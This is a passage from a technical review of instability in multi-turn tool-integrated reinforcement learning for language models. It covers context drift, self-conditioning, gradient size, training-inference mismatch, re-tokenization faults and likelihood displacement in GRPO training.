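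Some of the lost marks could come from failures to follow the prompt rather than from drift, though. The published prompt for multi-turn solutions requires complete scripts with imports, explicit print statements and an answer in a particular box or function call. Base models follow instructions poorly, so they may write code that doesn't run or put correct answers in the wrong place. Without a tool, the 32-billion-parameter model does worse than the 7-billion one on MATH500 but better on every other set, which would be odd if the scores measured only mathematical ability.

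Xue and colleagues removed one source of trouble by leaving out chat templates, whose special tokens are rare in base models' training data. Separating the remaining causes would require knowing how many failures contained the right number somewhere in the tool's output, and how many were already void before any feedback arrived.

### Whether later turns really become more random

The entropy jump that Dong and colleagues found after tool calls seems to support the second step in the chain. But every turn after the first begins just after tool feedback, so the jump could partly come from starting a new turn. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) found that entropy tends to spike at the start of each action and then decline as the model writes. This pattern was clear in software-engineering tasks but weaker in web search, where entropy stayed high throughout. Starting a new turn can't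 fully explain the jump, though, because Dong and colleagues found lower entropy early in the reasoning than after a call.

Under drift, randomness should also grow from one call to the next. Zhou and colleagues compared trajectories with different numbers of calls, using Gemma-4-31B on the MMMU-Pro question set, and the result depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. With OpenClaw, entropy peaked at the first call and then fell, for both right and wrong answers. With OpenCode, the entropy of wrong trajectories rose until about four calls. Each call count covers a different set of trajectories, so the curves partly reflect which questions needed more calls. Even so, a general law of drift seems unlikely to produce opposite trends in the same model.

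### Experiments that edit the history

The last step, in which bad text in the context leads to worse text later, has much better evidence than the earlier steps because researchers have altered the context directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors.

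A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Context length had a separate effect: the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the length effect largely disappeared but self-conditioning remained.

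This supports the idea that earlier turns in a trajectory can make later turns worse. But the planted errors were ordinary numbers in the correct format, with no tool involved, so the experiment does not test whether an unfamiliar tool output can start this decline. It also suggests a different mechanism, in which the model continues a pattern of wrong answers instead of becoming more random.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success at the task rather than a likely continuation of the context, or the models may benefit from having their reasoning from previous turns deleted. If the second explanation is right, the protection may not extend to tool-integrated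 reasoning of the kind described here, where everything stays in the context. Keeping only the most recent turns improved the performance of Gemma3-12B, a model without thinking, and shorter windows worked better. Dropping older turns suits a running total, which needs only the last answer, better than a long proof, which may rely on earlier steps.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in annotated failures from realistic agent tasks. They judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it. These are rough estimates because they selected cases in which the annotator described repeated mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

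In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, process a long series of records and write a running count on each line. Shortly after the hundredth record, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest line and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs, the error was still present 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The software always chose the most probable token, which shows that an error can persist without random sampling.

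A second experiment by Serval is closer to tool feedback because it inserts text that the model did not write. When a block of irrelevant prose and fake codes came before each record, the count went wrong in 20 of 20 runs, but it went wrong in none of the runs without the block. The model still handled the current record about as well as it did without the block. On one machine, its error rate in copying a code and adding two numbers was 0.58% with the block and 0.77% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The software removed each block from the history after use, but the wrong counts stayed. The inserted text therefore mainly damaged what the model had to carry forward from its own earlier lines, and did not turn its output into nonsense.

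Correcting the count once was much less reliable than correcting it at every step. In a shorter version of this test, Serval gave a single reminder just after the first error, and in 5 of 15 runs the count was never right again. If code interpreters have a similar effect, one clean output may not be enough for the model to recover.

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) comes closer to testing the first link because it changes the tool's reply. It pairs clean replies with faulty ones and tracks a likelihood-based score over the next calls. Only complete failures had a consistent effect, which shrank from a median of 0.028 at one call to 0.008 at the next. Replies with inconsistent content in a valid format barely changed the score. This is the opposite of compounding drift, at least over a few calls, but the study had only 53 clean replies,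 and a likelihood score can miss a confident wrong decision.

The best evidence from an actual code interpreter comes from removing failed tool calls. When *PruneTIR* did this, Qwen3-8B needed far fewer turns to resolve undefined names and syntax errors. In one case without pruning, a run of errors led the model to stop checking its work and answer 16 instead of the correct 385. In another, it kept retrying a broken call until it ran out of turns. Neither case involves the gibberish shown in the four-turn plot, and pruning removes the model's faulty code along with the traceback, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing unfamiliar text alone.

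Bai and colleagues give another reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main problem. They found that code that runs but contains a logical flaw can hurt performance, while code that fails to run may still lead to a correct solution because the error prompts the model to revise its work. A traceback is usually less familiar to the model than a wrong number, but it makes the mistake much easier to notice.

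## From improbable tokens to exploding gradients

An improbable token in a late turn does lasting harm only if training turns it into a large or misleading update. Xue and colleagues explain how this happens with a formula for the gradient, the vector the optimiser uses to set the direction and size of parameter changes. Another team, which also includes two of Xue's colleagues, Yingru Li and Qian Liu, traced similar failures to the training software, in which two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. The explanations overlap because this mismatch has little effect on tokens the model was nearly certain of, but they require different fixes.

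### The gradient from a single token

A language model's last layer gives each token $j$ in the vocabulary a raw score $z_j$, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, $P(j) = e^{z_j}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$. Proposition 3.1 in *SimpleTIR* gives the size of the gradient with respect to the logits at position $t$, where the policy sampled token $c$. Leaving out the constant $1/G$, it is

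$$\|\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{J}\|_2 = \frac{m_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,|\hat{A}_i|}{n_i}\,\sqrt{(1-P(c))^2+\sum_{j\neq c}P(j)^2}$$

The feedback mask $m_{i,t}$, the number $n_i$ of tokens the model wrote, the importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ are as defined earlier. The gate $g_{i,t}$ is 0 if clipping has set the token's gradient to zero and 1 otherwise. The derivative of $\ln P(c)$ is $1-P(c)$ with respect to the sampled token's logit and $-P(j)$ with respect to the logit of every other token $j$. The sum of the squares of these derivatives is the expression under the square root.

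Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest so thinly that the squares of the other probabilities are negligible. If it samples the likely token, the square root is about $\sqrt{0.05^2} = 0.05$. If it samples a token with a probability of 0.001, the square root is $\sqrt{0.999^2+0.95^2} \approx 1.38$, about 28 times as large.

Xue and colleagues say this term sustains large gradients when an otherwise confident policy draws an unlikely token, but such draws are rare. Averaged over the tokens a policy would sample itself, the squared term is $1-\sum_j P(j)^2$, which is about 0.10 for the confident policy above and 0.999 for one that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand tokens. So turns with more randomness produce larger gradients on average, as the drift hypothesis requires. But the square root of the squared term can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about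 1.41, so it can't make gradients explode.

### The unbounded ratio

The importance ratio has no such ceiling. If a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the policy has hardly changed, but the ratio is 100. Clipping limits such a rise only when the advantage is positive. In the earlier example with one success in four attempts, clipping therefore zeroes the gradient term for such a token in the successful trajectory, but in a failed one, where the advantage is −0.58, the term is multiplied by the full ratio of 100.

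That token contributes $100 \times 0.58 \times 1.38 \approx 80$ before division by the trajectory's length. A likely token from the same trajectory, with a ratio of 1, contributes about 0.03. If the other 1,999 tokens in the trajectory are all likely, their contributions add up to about 58, which is less than the contribution of the one unlikely token.

The update is sensible in direction, since it lowers the probability of a token from a failed attempt, but it is too large. Xue and colleagues cap the norm of the whole gradient at 1, which limits the size of the step but not the imbalance between tokens within it. If one token pushes the norm to 50, the cap divides every token's contribution by 50. One-in-a-million tokens are also less rare in training than they sound, because each of their updates draws on 1,280 responses of up to 16,384 tokens, or as many as 21 million tokens in total.

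The proposition holds for any improbable token, whether the cause is a strange traceback, a hard problem, or a high sampling temperature. The link to tool feedback is therefore an empirical claim, based on the plotted trajectory and the comparison of single-turn with multi-turn training described in the last section.

A run that makes a single update per batch would help to test this account. Under the formula, the ratio moves away from 1 only when the trainer reuses a batch, so such a run should have no ratio spikes.

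### Four failed runs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported such runs in a post titled *When Speed Kills Stability*, published about two weeks after *SimpleTIR*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on multi-turn tool-integrated reasoning with GRPO. Each step used 1,024 trajectories, 16 for each of 64 questions. Some runs made one update with the whole batch, and others split it into four updates of 256 trajectories. In four runs, including at least one of each kind, learning was stable for a period, then the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed.

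The importance ratio, as GRPO normally computes it, can't have caused the gradient explosion in the single-update failures, because $\rho$ is fixed at 1 there. With that ratio, no token's logit gradient can exceed $1.41\,|\hat{A}_i|/n_i$. The gradient with respect to the parameters can still grow, because it also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, which the proposition doesn't cover.

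Liu and colleagues tried the standard fixes, but none worked. Since even the simpler runs failed, they suspected a mismatch between the program that generates the trajectories and the one that trains on them, rather than a problem with the algorithm itself.

### Two programs, one set of parameters

An inference engine such as vLLM generates trajectories quickly, and a training framework such as FSDP then recomputes every token's probability to find the gradient. Both use the same parameters and in theory compute the same function, but computers round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 1000 when added from left to right, but 1001 when the small numbers are added first. The training-inference mismatch is the difference between the two programs' probabilities for the same token.

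*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the inference engine and the trainer on a sentence by Qwen3-8B that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs nearly agree on most of the words, but after "states" the inference engine gave the highest probability to "that", while the trainer gave it to a colon and a line break. In a training run with a smaller model, the average disagreement was tiny, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, tend to have larger gaps because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks the token passes through.

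Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact formula for how much this matters. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for the sampled token, $q$ the inference engine's, and $k = p/q$ the mismatch ratio. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Then

$$k - 1 = (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

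With a disagreement of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.006 for a token of probability 0.99 and 1.65 for one of probability 0.001. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, had already proved a bound that shrinks with $1-p$ in the same way. Yu and colleagues also found that $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on confidence, with its spread changing by less than a factor of two across six orders of magnitude in $1-p$. So the programs don't compute unlikely tokens much less accurately, but the same error changes the ratio more for those tokens.

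This supports the drift hypothesis less than it might seem to. In the example, the ratio is 1.58 at a probability of 0.1 and only 1.65 at one in a million. The mismatch therefore affects mildly uncertain text almost as much as gibberish, and a lot of ordinary reasoning is mildly uncertain.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe a "vicious cycle" that is particularly acute in agentic training. Tool use could plausibly contribute to such a cycle. Microsoft found that the reference policy often gives low probabilities to text after tool calls, and such text would have more tokens on which the two programs can disagree. Measuring $\varepsilon$ separately before and after tool calls would show whether unfamiliar feedback also makes the disagreement itself larger.

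### Reweighting tokens or whole trajectories

The usual correction multiplies each token's term in the objective by $k_t$. A token that the inference engine draws too often, by the trainer's reckoning, then counts for less. Because a few ratios can be enormous, trainers impose a cap $\tau$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, set out the two common versions, truncated importance sampling (TIS) and masked importance sampling (MIS):

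$$w^{\text{TIS}} = \min(k,\,\tau) \qquad\qquad w^{\text{MIS}} = k\cdot\mathbf{1}[k\le\tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so masking discards an extreme weight, whereas truncation shrinks it. The ratio $k$ is computed for one token at the token level, while at the sequence level it is the product $K = \prod_t k_t$ over everything the model wrote, and every token gets the same weight. The table shows two made-up trajectories of 1,000 tokens with $\tau = 2$.

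| Correction | One token has a ratio of 5, the rest 1 | Every token has a ratio of 1.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level TIS | The odd token gets a weight of 2 | All weights stay at 1.002 |
| Token-level MIS | The odd token drops out | All weights stay at 1.002 |
| Sequence-level TIS | Every token gets a weight of 2 | The product is 7.4, so every token gets a weight of 2 |
| Sequence-level MIS | The whole trajectory drops out | The whole trajectory drops out |

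Token-level weights correct the choice of each token given its context, but not how often that context arises, so they leave a bias. Li and Liu (2025) point out that exact sequence-level weights are unbiased, but their variance grows exponentially with length, which is a serious drawback for tool use, where one trajectory may run to ten turns. One compromise is the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1.002 in the right-hand column however long the trajectory is. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a sequence mask of this kind, so the problem is evidently not confined to small models.

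Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for discarding whole sequences in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They note that ordinary clipping relies on the assumption that a large ratio means the policy has moved. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the inference engine gave it 0.002, the ratio is 200 before any learning, and clipping doesn't limit it when the advantage is negative. Masking only that token would prevent the spike, but the trainer's policy would still differ from the inference engine's, and errors early in a sequence affect every later context.

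Their theory supports this only loosely. They reject the classical bound on the resulting error because it is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens with a small divergence per token, while the largest possible reward is 1. Their own best bound for similar values is 4.1, which is much lower but still above the largest possible reward. The experiments are more persuasive. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics, clipping widened the gap between the programs and worsened the scores, while masking sequences by either their worst or their average divergence kept training stable. A drawback of using a fixed threshold on the worst token is that it rejects long solutions more often, because they have more chances to contain a token that exceeds it.

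The training library Swift has a narrower mask that removes a sequence only if its divergence exceeds a threshold and its advantage is negative, a case that clipping does not cover.

### Training with the mismatch removed

None of this shows that the mismatch causes collapse, since a failing policy might produce both uncertain text and large mismatches. The zero-mismatch study tested whether it does by using VeXact, an inference engine that shares the trainer's code and fixes the order of every addition, so its results match the trainer's to the last bit.

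The first comparison trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with one update per batch. With vLLM, the run improved and then declined after step 280, and its validation score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run kept improving and its score reached 0.534. In GRPO runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then fell to almost zero after step 1,665. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

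In those vLLM runs, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities for the importance ratio. The reward still dropped to about 0.4 when the ratio used the inference engine's own probabilities instead. The proposed explanation is that the optimiser improves the trainer's version of the policy, while the engine's version generates the text. In the first ten steps of a check on grade-school problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. Token-level truncation combined with rejection of whole sequences came closest to the VeXact curve.

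This is strong evidence that rounding differences can wreck a training run. The tasks were all plain-text mathematics without tools, so a gradient explosion in a multi-turn tool run is not in itself a sign of unfamiliar feedback. But the mismatch doesn't straightforwardly explain Xue and colleagues' results, because their single-turn run trained smoothly while their multi-turn run collapsed. Multi-turn training might amplify the mismatch through longer and less certain text, or drift might cause harm independently. A multi-turn tool run on a zero-mismatch engine would largely settle this, because rounding could not be the cause if the run still collapsed.

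### Whether the mismatch is a cause or a symptom

Zhang and colleagues see the mismatch as part of a problem with the optimisation. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, the mismatch surged around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed it, even though the software and its rounding stayed the same. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the parameters into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects.

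Their remedy keeps the normal learning rate until the average response suddenly lengthens. This happened at around step 100, when responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They treat this surge as an early warning and halve the learning rate at intervals of 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge. This stabilised both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and raised their best scores.

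The indicator adds up log-probabilities over a response instead of averaging them, so longer responses can raise it even if no token is computed less accurately. The learning-rate result doesn't depend on the indicator, however, because accuracy also collapsed at the higher rate. That result is also consistent with the VeXact experiments. If mismatch makes updates noisier and noisy updates make the mismatch worse, then either removing the mismatch or shrinking the updates would break the loop.

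Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the gap into two parts that behave differently. Write $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the parameters that the inference engine was using. For a sampled token $y$ with context $h$,

$$\ln\frac{p_\theta(y \mid h)}{q(y \mid h)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_\theta(y \mid h)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid h)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid h)}{q(y \mid h)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

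In their runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, while the policy lag, which arises when the trainer has updated its parameters but the engine still uses old ones, grew with every update. The constant discrepancy seems to conflict with the claim that rounding differences escalate, but these runs lasted only 40 steps, on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the surge Zhang and colleagues reported came at around step 300.

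The split matters because the right correction depends on the source. The smaller model, trained on an arithmetic puzzle, reached 46.5% accuracy when the engine had current parameters and normal precision. Score centring, which subtracts the engine's average gradient direction at each position, matched that accuracy with a low-precision engine but reached only 12.2% with a stale one. Truncated importance sampling reached 43.2% with the low-precision engine and 20.9% with the stale one, and combining the two methods gave 46.0% and 32.0%, respectively. Policy lag is likely to be common in tool use because large systems often train asynchronously, so short trajectories finish and update the policy while longer ones are still running.

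Experiments disagree about which correction works best. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, only token-level truncation prevented the collapse, and most of the alternatives eventually failed more completely than the uncorrected run. Yu and colleagues' results ranked the corrections differently when they trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs.

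| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token-level TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop (drops tokens outside a fixed band) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Sequence-level TIS | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Sequence-level MIS | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

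The paper's own method, calibrated importance sampling, replaces the fixed cap with $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is 2.3. A token of probability 0.001 may therefore have a weight of up to 3.3, and one of probability 0.9 only 1.23. Many gaps in the table are no larger than the variation between runs. The uncorrected runs also finished above the untrained models, so the comparison is better evidence about final accuracy than about preventing collapse.

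In a side experiment, they lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, which truncated about as many tokens as their own method does but concentrated the truncation on unlikely ones. The smallest model's average accuracy fell to 8.9%, from 28.9% before training. This result counts against treating improbable tokens as simply harmful, since they evidently carry much of what the model needs to learn. It may also partly explain why Xue and colleagues had little success with filters based on low probability or high ratios.

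### When the trainer reads a different history

In multi-turn work the two programs may not even be scoring a token in the same context. Agent software often shortens or summarises the history before each turn, while the trainer recomputes probabilities with the full record. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, write the ratio that results as

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \text{full history})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid \text{shortened history})}$$

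This ratio differs from 1 even if the parameters are identical and the arithmetic is exact. Under GRPO with Qwen3-8B, the geometric mean of the trainer's probability divided by the engine's was 0.89 on mathematical tasks and recovered to 0.97 after 30 steps. On knowledge tasks with web search, it began at about 0.80 and reached only 0.83 after 14 steps. These per-token differences compound over a turn. At an average of 0.89 per token, the product over 100 tokens is about 0.00001.

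Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO) records the exact context the model received at each turn and trains on it. It also works backwards through the trajectory, starting from the last turn. It restores the environment to the state just before that turn, samples several alternative continuations and updates the policy by comparing their rewards. It then does the same for the turn before, using the updated policy to play out the rest. Because the alternatives share a starting point, differences in their rewards come from the turn in question and the chance events after it, not from earlier turns.

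Across eight benchmarks RTPO averaged 61.7%, against 53.7% for GRPO, 57.7% for SeeUPO, which also updates turn by turn, and 37.0% for the untrained model. (The advantages of 21.50% and 10.76% in the abstract are differences between percentage gains over the untrained model, not percentage points.)

A control experiment suggests that much of RTPO's lead comes from handling the history correctly. When every method received the full history during sampling as well, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematical benchmarks and the best competitor averaged 78.2%. Full histories helped far more than the choice of algorithm did, raising SeeUPO's average on the same benchmarks from 48.8% to 76.3%. Some of that gain must come from the extra information in a full history, so it does not measure the mismatch alone. Still, when a multi-turn run goes wrong, it is worth comparing the contexts before blaming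 the tool's output.

Sinha and colleagues suggested that deleting old reasoning may protect a model from self-conditioning on its earlier mistakes, but this also biases the gradient if the trainer does not make the same deletions.

### Re-tokenization errors that look like drift

A more mundane fault can produce almost the same symptoms as drift. To find a tool call, the training loop decodes the model's tokens into text. After adding the tool's reply, many loops encode the whole conversation into tokens again for the next turn. The new tokens can differ from the ones the model sampled, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Suppose the model wrote `print` as the two tokens `pr` and `int`, and the encoder turns the text into the single token `print`. The trainer then computes a gradient for a token that the policy never sampled and may have given a very low probability.

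Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes this fault in practice. Single-turn training runs cleanly, but once the model can call tools, the loss occasionally spikes for no obvious reason. The fault is intermittent because the encoding usually gives back the original tokens, and the code may run for a long time without crashing. The drift hypothesis also predicts stable single-turn training, unstable multi-turn training and improbable tokens in the model's own turns.

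Reading the low-probability text can help distinguish drift from re-tokenization. Drift should produce garbled sentences, whereas re-tokenization can give a low probability to a sensible line of code. This only helps early in training, because a policy trained on enough bad gradients may start writing nonsense too.

The fix is to keep the original tokens and never rebuild them from text, a rule known as token-in, token-out. The Miles training framework applies it to model calls, tool outputs, messages from the surrounding software and resumed turns (LMSYS, 2026). Li, Zhou and Lan follow the same rule, which removes re-tokenization as a source of mismatch in their experiments. A simple test for the fault is to store the token IDs during sampling and check that the trainer scores exactly the same ones. Without that check, improbable tokens seen after tool calls could come from a bug in the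 training loop.

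## How the final reward comes to discourage correct tool use

A multi-turn run can go wrong even if the software is exact and the tool's output is familiar, because the reward covers the whole trajectory. When a later mistake spoils the answer, GRPO penalises the flawless code before it as heavily as the mistake itself. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward or the blame is called the credit-assignment problem.

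Xue and colleagues say that improbable tokens cause misplaced credit as well as exploding gradients. These tokens are more common in later turns, but the penalty from the final reward also falls on the sound turns before them. The researchers argue that this pushes the policy towards single-turn answers, which give it fewer chances to fail.

However, training can still reinforce a good turn that is sometimes penalised. If a good search makes a right answer more likely, it will appear in a larger share of successful trajectories than of failed ones, and its average advantage will be positive. In the earlier group with one success in four attempts, suppose the success and two of the three failures contain the same good search. Its advantages sum to $1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 \approx 0.58$, so the search is still reinforced overall. Any explanation of how training discourages correct tool use must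 therefore show why the penalties outweigh the rewards.

### How a penalty spreads to correct responses

Deng and colleagues blame the likelihood displacement mentioned earlier. They study a "lazy" form, which covers cases where the probability of correct responses hardly rises as well as those where it falls. For turn $k$ of a correct trajectory, the change in log-probability is

$$\Delta_k = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(l_k \mid q, l_0, f_0, \ldots, l_{k-1}, f_{k-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(l_k \mid q, l_0, f_0, \ldots, l_{k-1}, f_{k-1})}$$

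Displacement occurs in that turn if $\Delta_k \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is zero, negative or a small positive number. It occurs in the whole response if $\sum_k \Delta_k \le \epsilon$.

Their theorem gives two conditions under which wrong responses can drag down a correct one: the policy gives the wrong responses a low probability, and it represents them much as it represents the correct one. Let $h$ be the hidden state, the vector in which the model summarises the context, before a correct token $c$, and let $h'$ be the hidden state before a wrong token $w$. Penalising $w$ changes the log-probability of $c$ in proportion to

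$$-\,\langle e_c - \pi,\; e_w - \pi' \rangle\,\langle h, h' \rangle$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ list the policy's probabilities in the two contexts, and $e_c$ is a list with a 1 for token $c$ and 0 for every other token. Angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The factor $\langle h, h' \rangle$ is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. The vector $e_w - \pi'$ is the prediction error on the wrong token. Its length, which is the square root in Xue and colleagues' gradient formula, is large when $w$ is improbable. Rewarded tokens contribute terms of the opposite sign, and the correct response loses probability when the penalties outweigh them.

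Penalizing a wrong token can make the correct one less likely. Suppose both tokens have the same context, and the policy gives probability 0.10 to the correct token, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.80 to a third. The penalty frees some probability, but it raises the third token's logit eight times as much as the correct token's. The first factor in the formula is about 0.54 for the correct token, so its log-probability falls. For the third token it is about −0.16, so that token becomes more likely.

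Right and wrong attempts can be very similar. Two trajectories from step 140 tried to answer who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. Both ran nearly the same search and retrieved much the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys". The other answered "North Queensland" and failed the exact-match test, so a sound search was penalised because the answer lacked one word.

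Deng and colleagues measured how often this overlap occurs. They counted the first search in a wrong trajectory as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful trajectory did. The share of wrong trajectories that began with a correct search rose to about 50% by step 110 and 60% by step 140. The first turn's likelihood also fell below the second's at roughly step 110. The first turn comes before any tool feedback, so unfamiliar feedback in the context can't directly explain this fall.

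### Three phases of decline

In these runs, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it declined slowly, although the reward was still rising and the gradient norm was stable. After step 120 it dropped sharply, and the gradient grew until it exploded. The reward began to fall before the explosion, so someone watching only for large gradients would notice the problem late.

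A slow decline in probability is not harmful in itself. A policy that learns two equally good ways to phrase a search may halve the probability of each without making its answers worse. However, Deng and colleagues argue that the decline reinforces itself in a "death spiral", because less probable responses have larger prediction errors and so cause more displacement.

One experiment measured the effect of single updates. It took the policy at various stages of training, applied one GRPO update for one question, measured the change in the correct responses' likelihood, and then restored the parameters. Between steps 120 and 140, the likelihood fell for more than half of the questions. This is more direct evidence than the training curves, because it shows what one update does. But the sample was small, with at most 50 questions before excluding those whose eight attempts were all right or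 all wrong.

Entropy also rose slowly and then surged, while response length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so longer trajectories or extra searches can't easily explain the surge. Deng and colleagues write in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that displacement affects both correct and incorrect responses. If both lose probability, that probability must go to text the policy did not sample, which fits the rising entropy.

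By the late stage, the model could write nonsense before its first tool call. Asked for the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*, it wrote a long passage containing phrases such as "hotrod literacy proving figures" before running a valid search. Xue and colleagues' drift hypothesis doesn't directly cover this case, though drift in earlier trajectories could still have damaged the policy through training.

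### Penalising the loss of likelihood

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a response worth keeping becomes less probable. For token $j$ of turn $k$ in trajectory $i$, let $d_{i,k,j}$ be its log-probability under the old policy minus its log-probability under the current one, so a positive value means the token has lost probability. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{LLDS}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{keep}}}\sum_{i,k}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_j d_{i,k,j} > 0\Big]\sum_j \max(0,\,d_{i,k,j})$$

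The sum covers only trajectories with an advantage of zero or more, and $N_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in them. The sum includes every trajectory in a group whose trajectories are all correct or all incorrect, because their advantages are zero. The trainer multiplies the penalty by a weight, usually 0.2, and adds it to the GRPO loss.

Suppose one token in a three-token turn loses 0.3 in log-probability and the other two gain 0.1 each. The turn has lost 0.1 overall, so the penalty applies to that token's 0.3 loss. If the other two had gained 0.2 each, the turn would have gained overall and there would be no penalty. In a comparison on the 3-billion-parameter models, this rule scored slightly higher on average than penalising every token that lost probability.

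The table gives average exact-match scores on the seven question-answering sets mentioned earlier. The GRPO and PPO scores come from Jin and colleagues, and the GRPO scores are from the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.312 | 0.303 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.350 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
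| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.483 |

Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four models, while the runs with the LLDS penalty kept improving. For the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, training collapsed around step 200 with no penalty and around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but was still stable at step 500 with a weight of 0.2.

Stability did not always bring more tool use. The 3-billion-parameter base model still searched only once per question with LLDS. Deng and colleagues then relaxed the penalty on the tokens of the final answer, so that it did less to protect early answers. The model began to search more than twice per question, and its average rose to 0.440. (That is 41% above the GRPO score in the table. The 45.2% in the abstract corresponds to a baseline of 0.303.)

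These results are good evidence that keeping likelihood from falling prevents collapse, at least when the tool is a search engine. They are weaker evidence that displacement is the root cause, because the penalty would also limit damage from noisy updates or numerical errors.

### Why tool calls can lose credit overall

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers an explanation based on token counts, using experiments with a Python interpreter. In the paper, tool tokens are the tokens the model writes to call the tool (here, its code), not the interpreter's output.

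The study trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics. Validation accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% scored by a reference without tools. The table compares averages from before and after the peak.

| Measure | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories that use the tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Tool calls that run successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
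| Tool calls per correct trajectory | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Tool calls per wrong trajectory | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model called the tool about as often as before, but its code failed more frequently, and the extra calls were in trajectories that ended in wrong answers.

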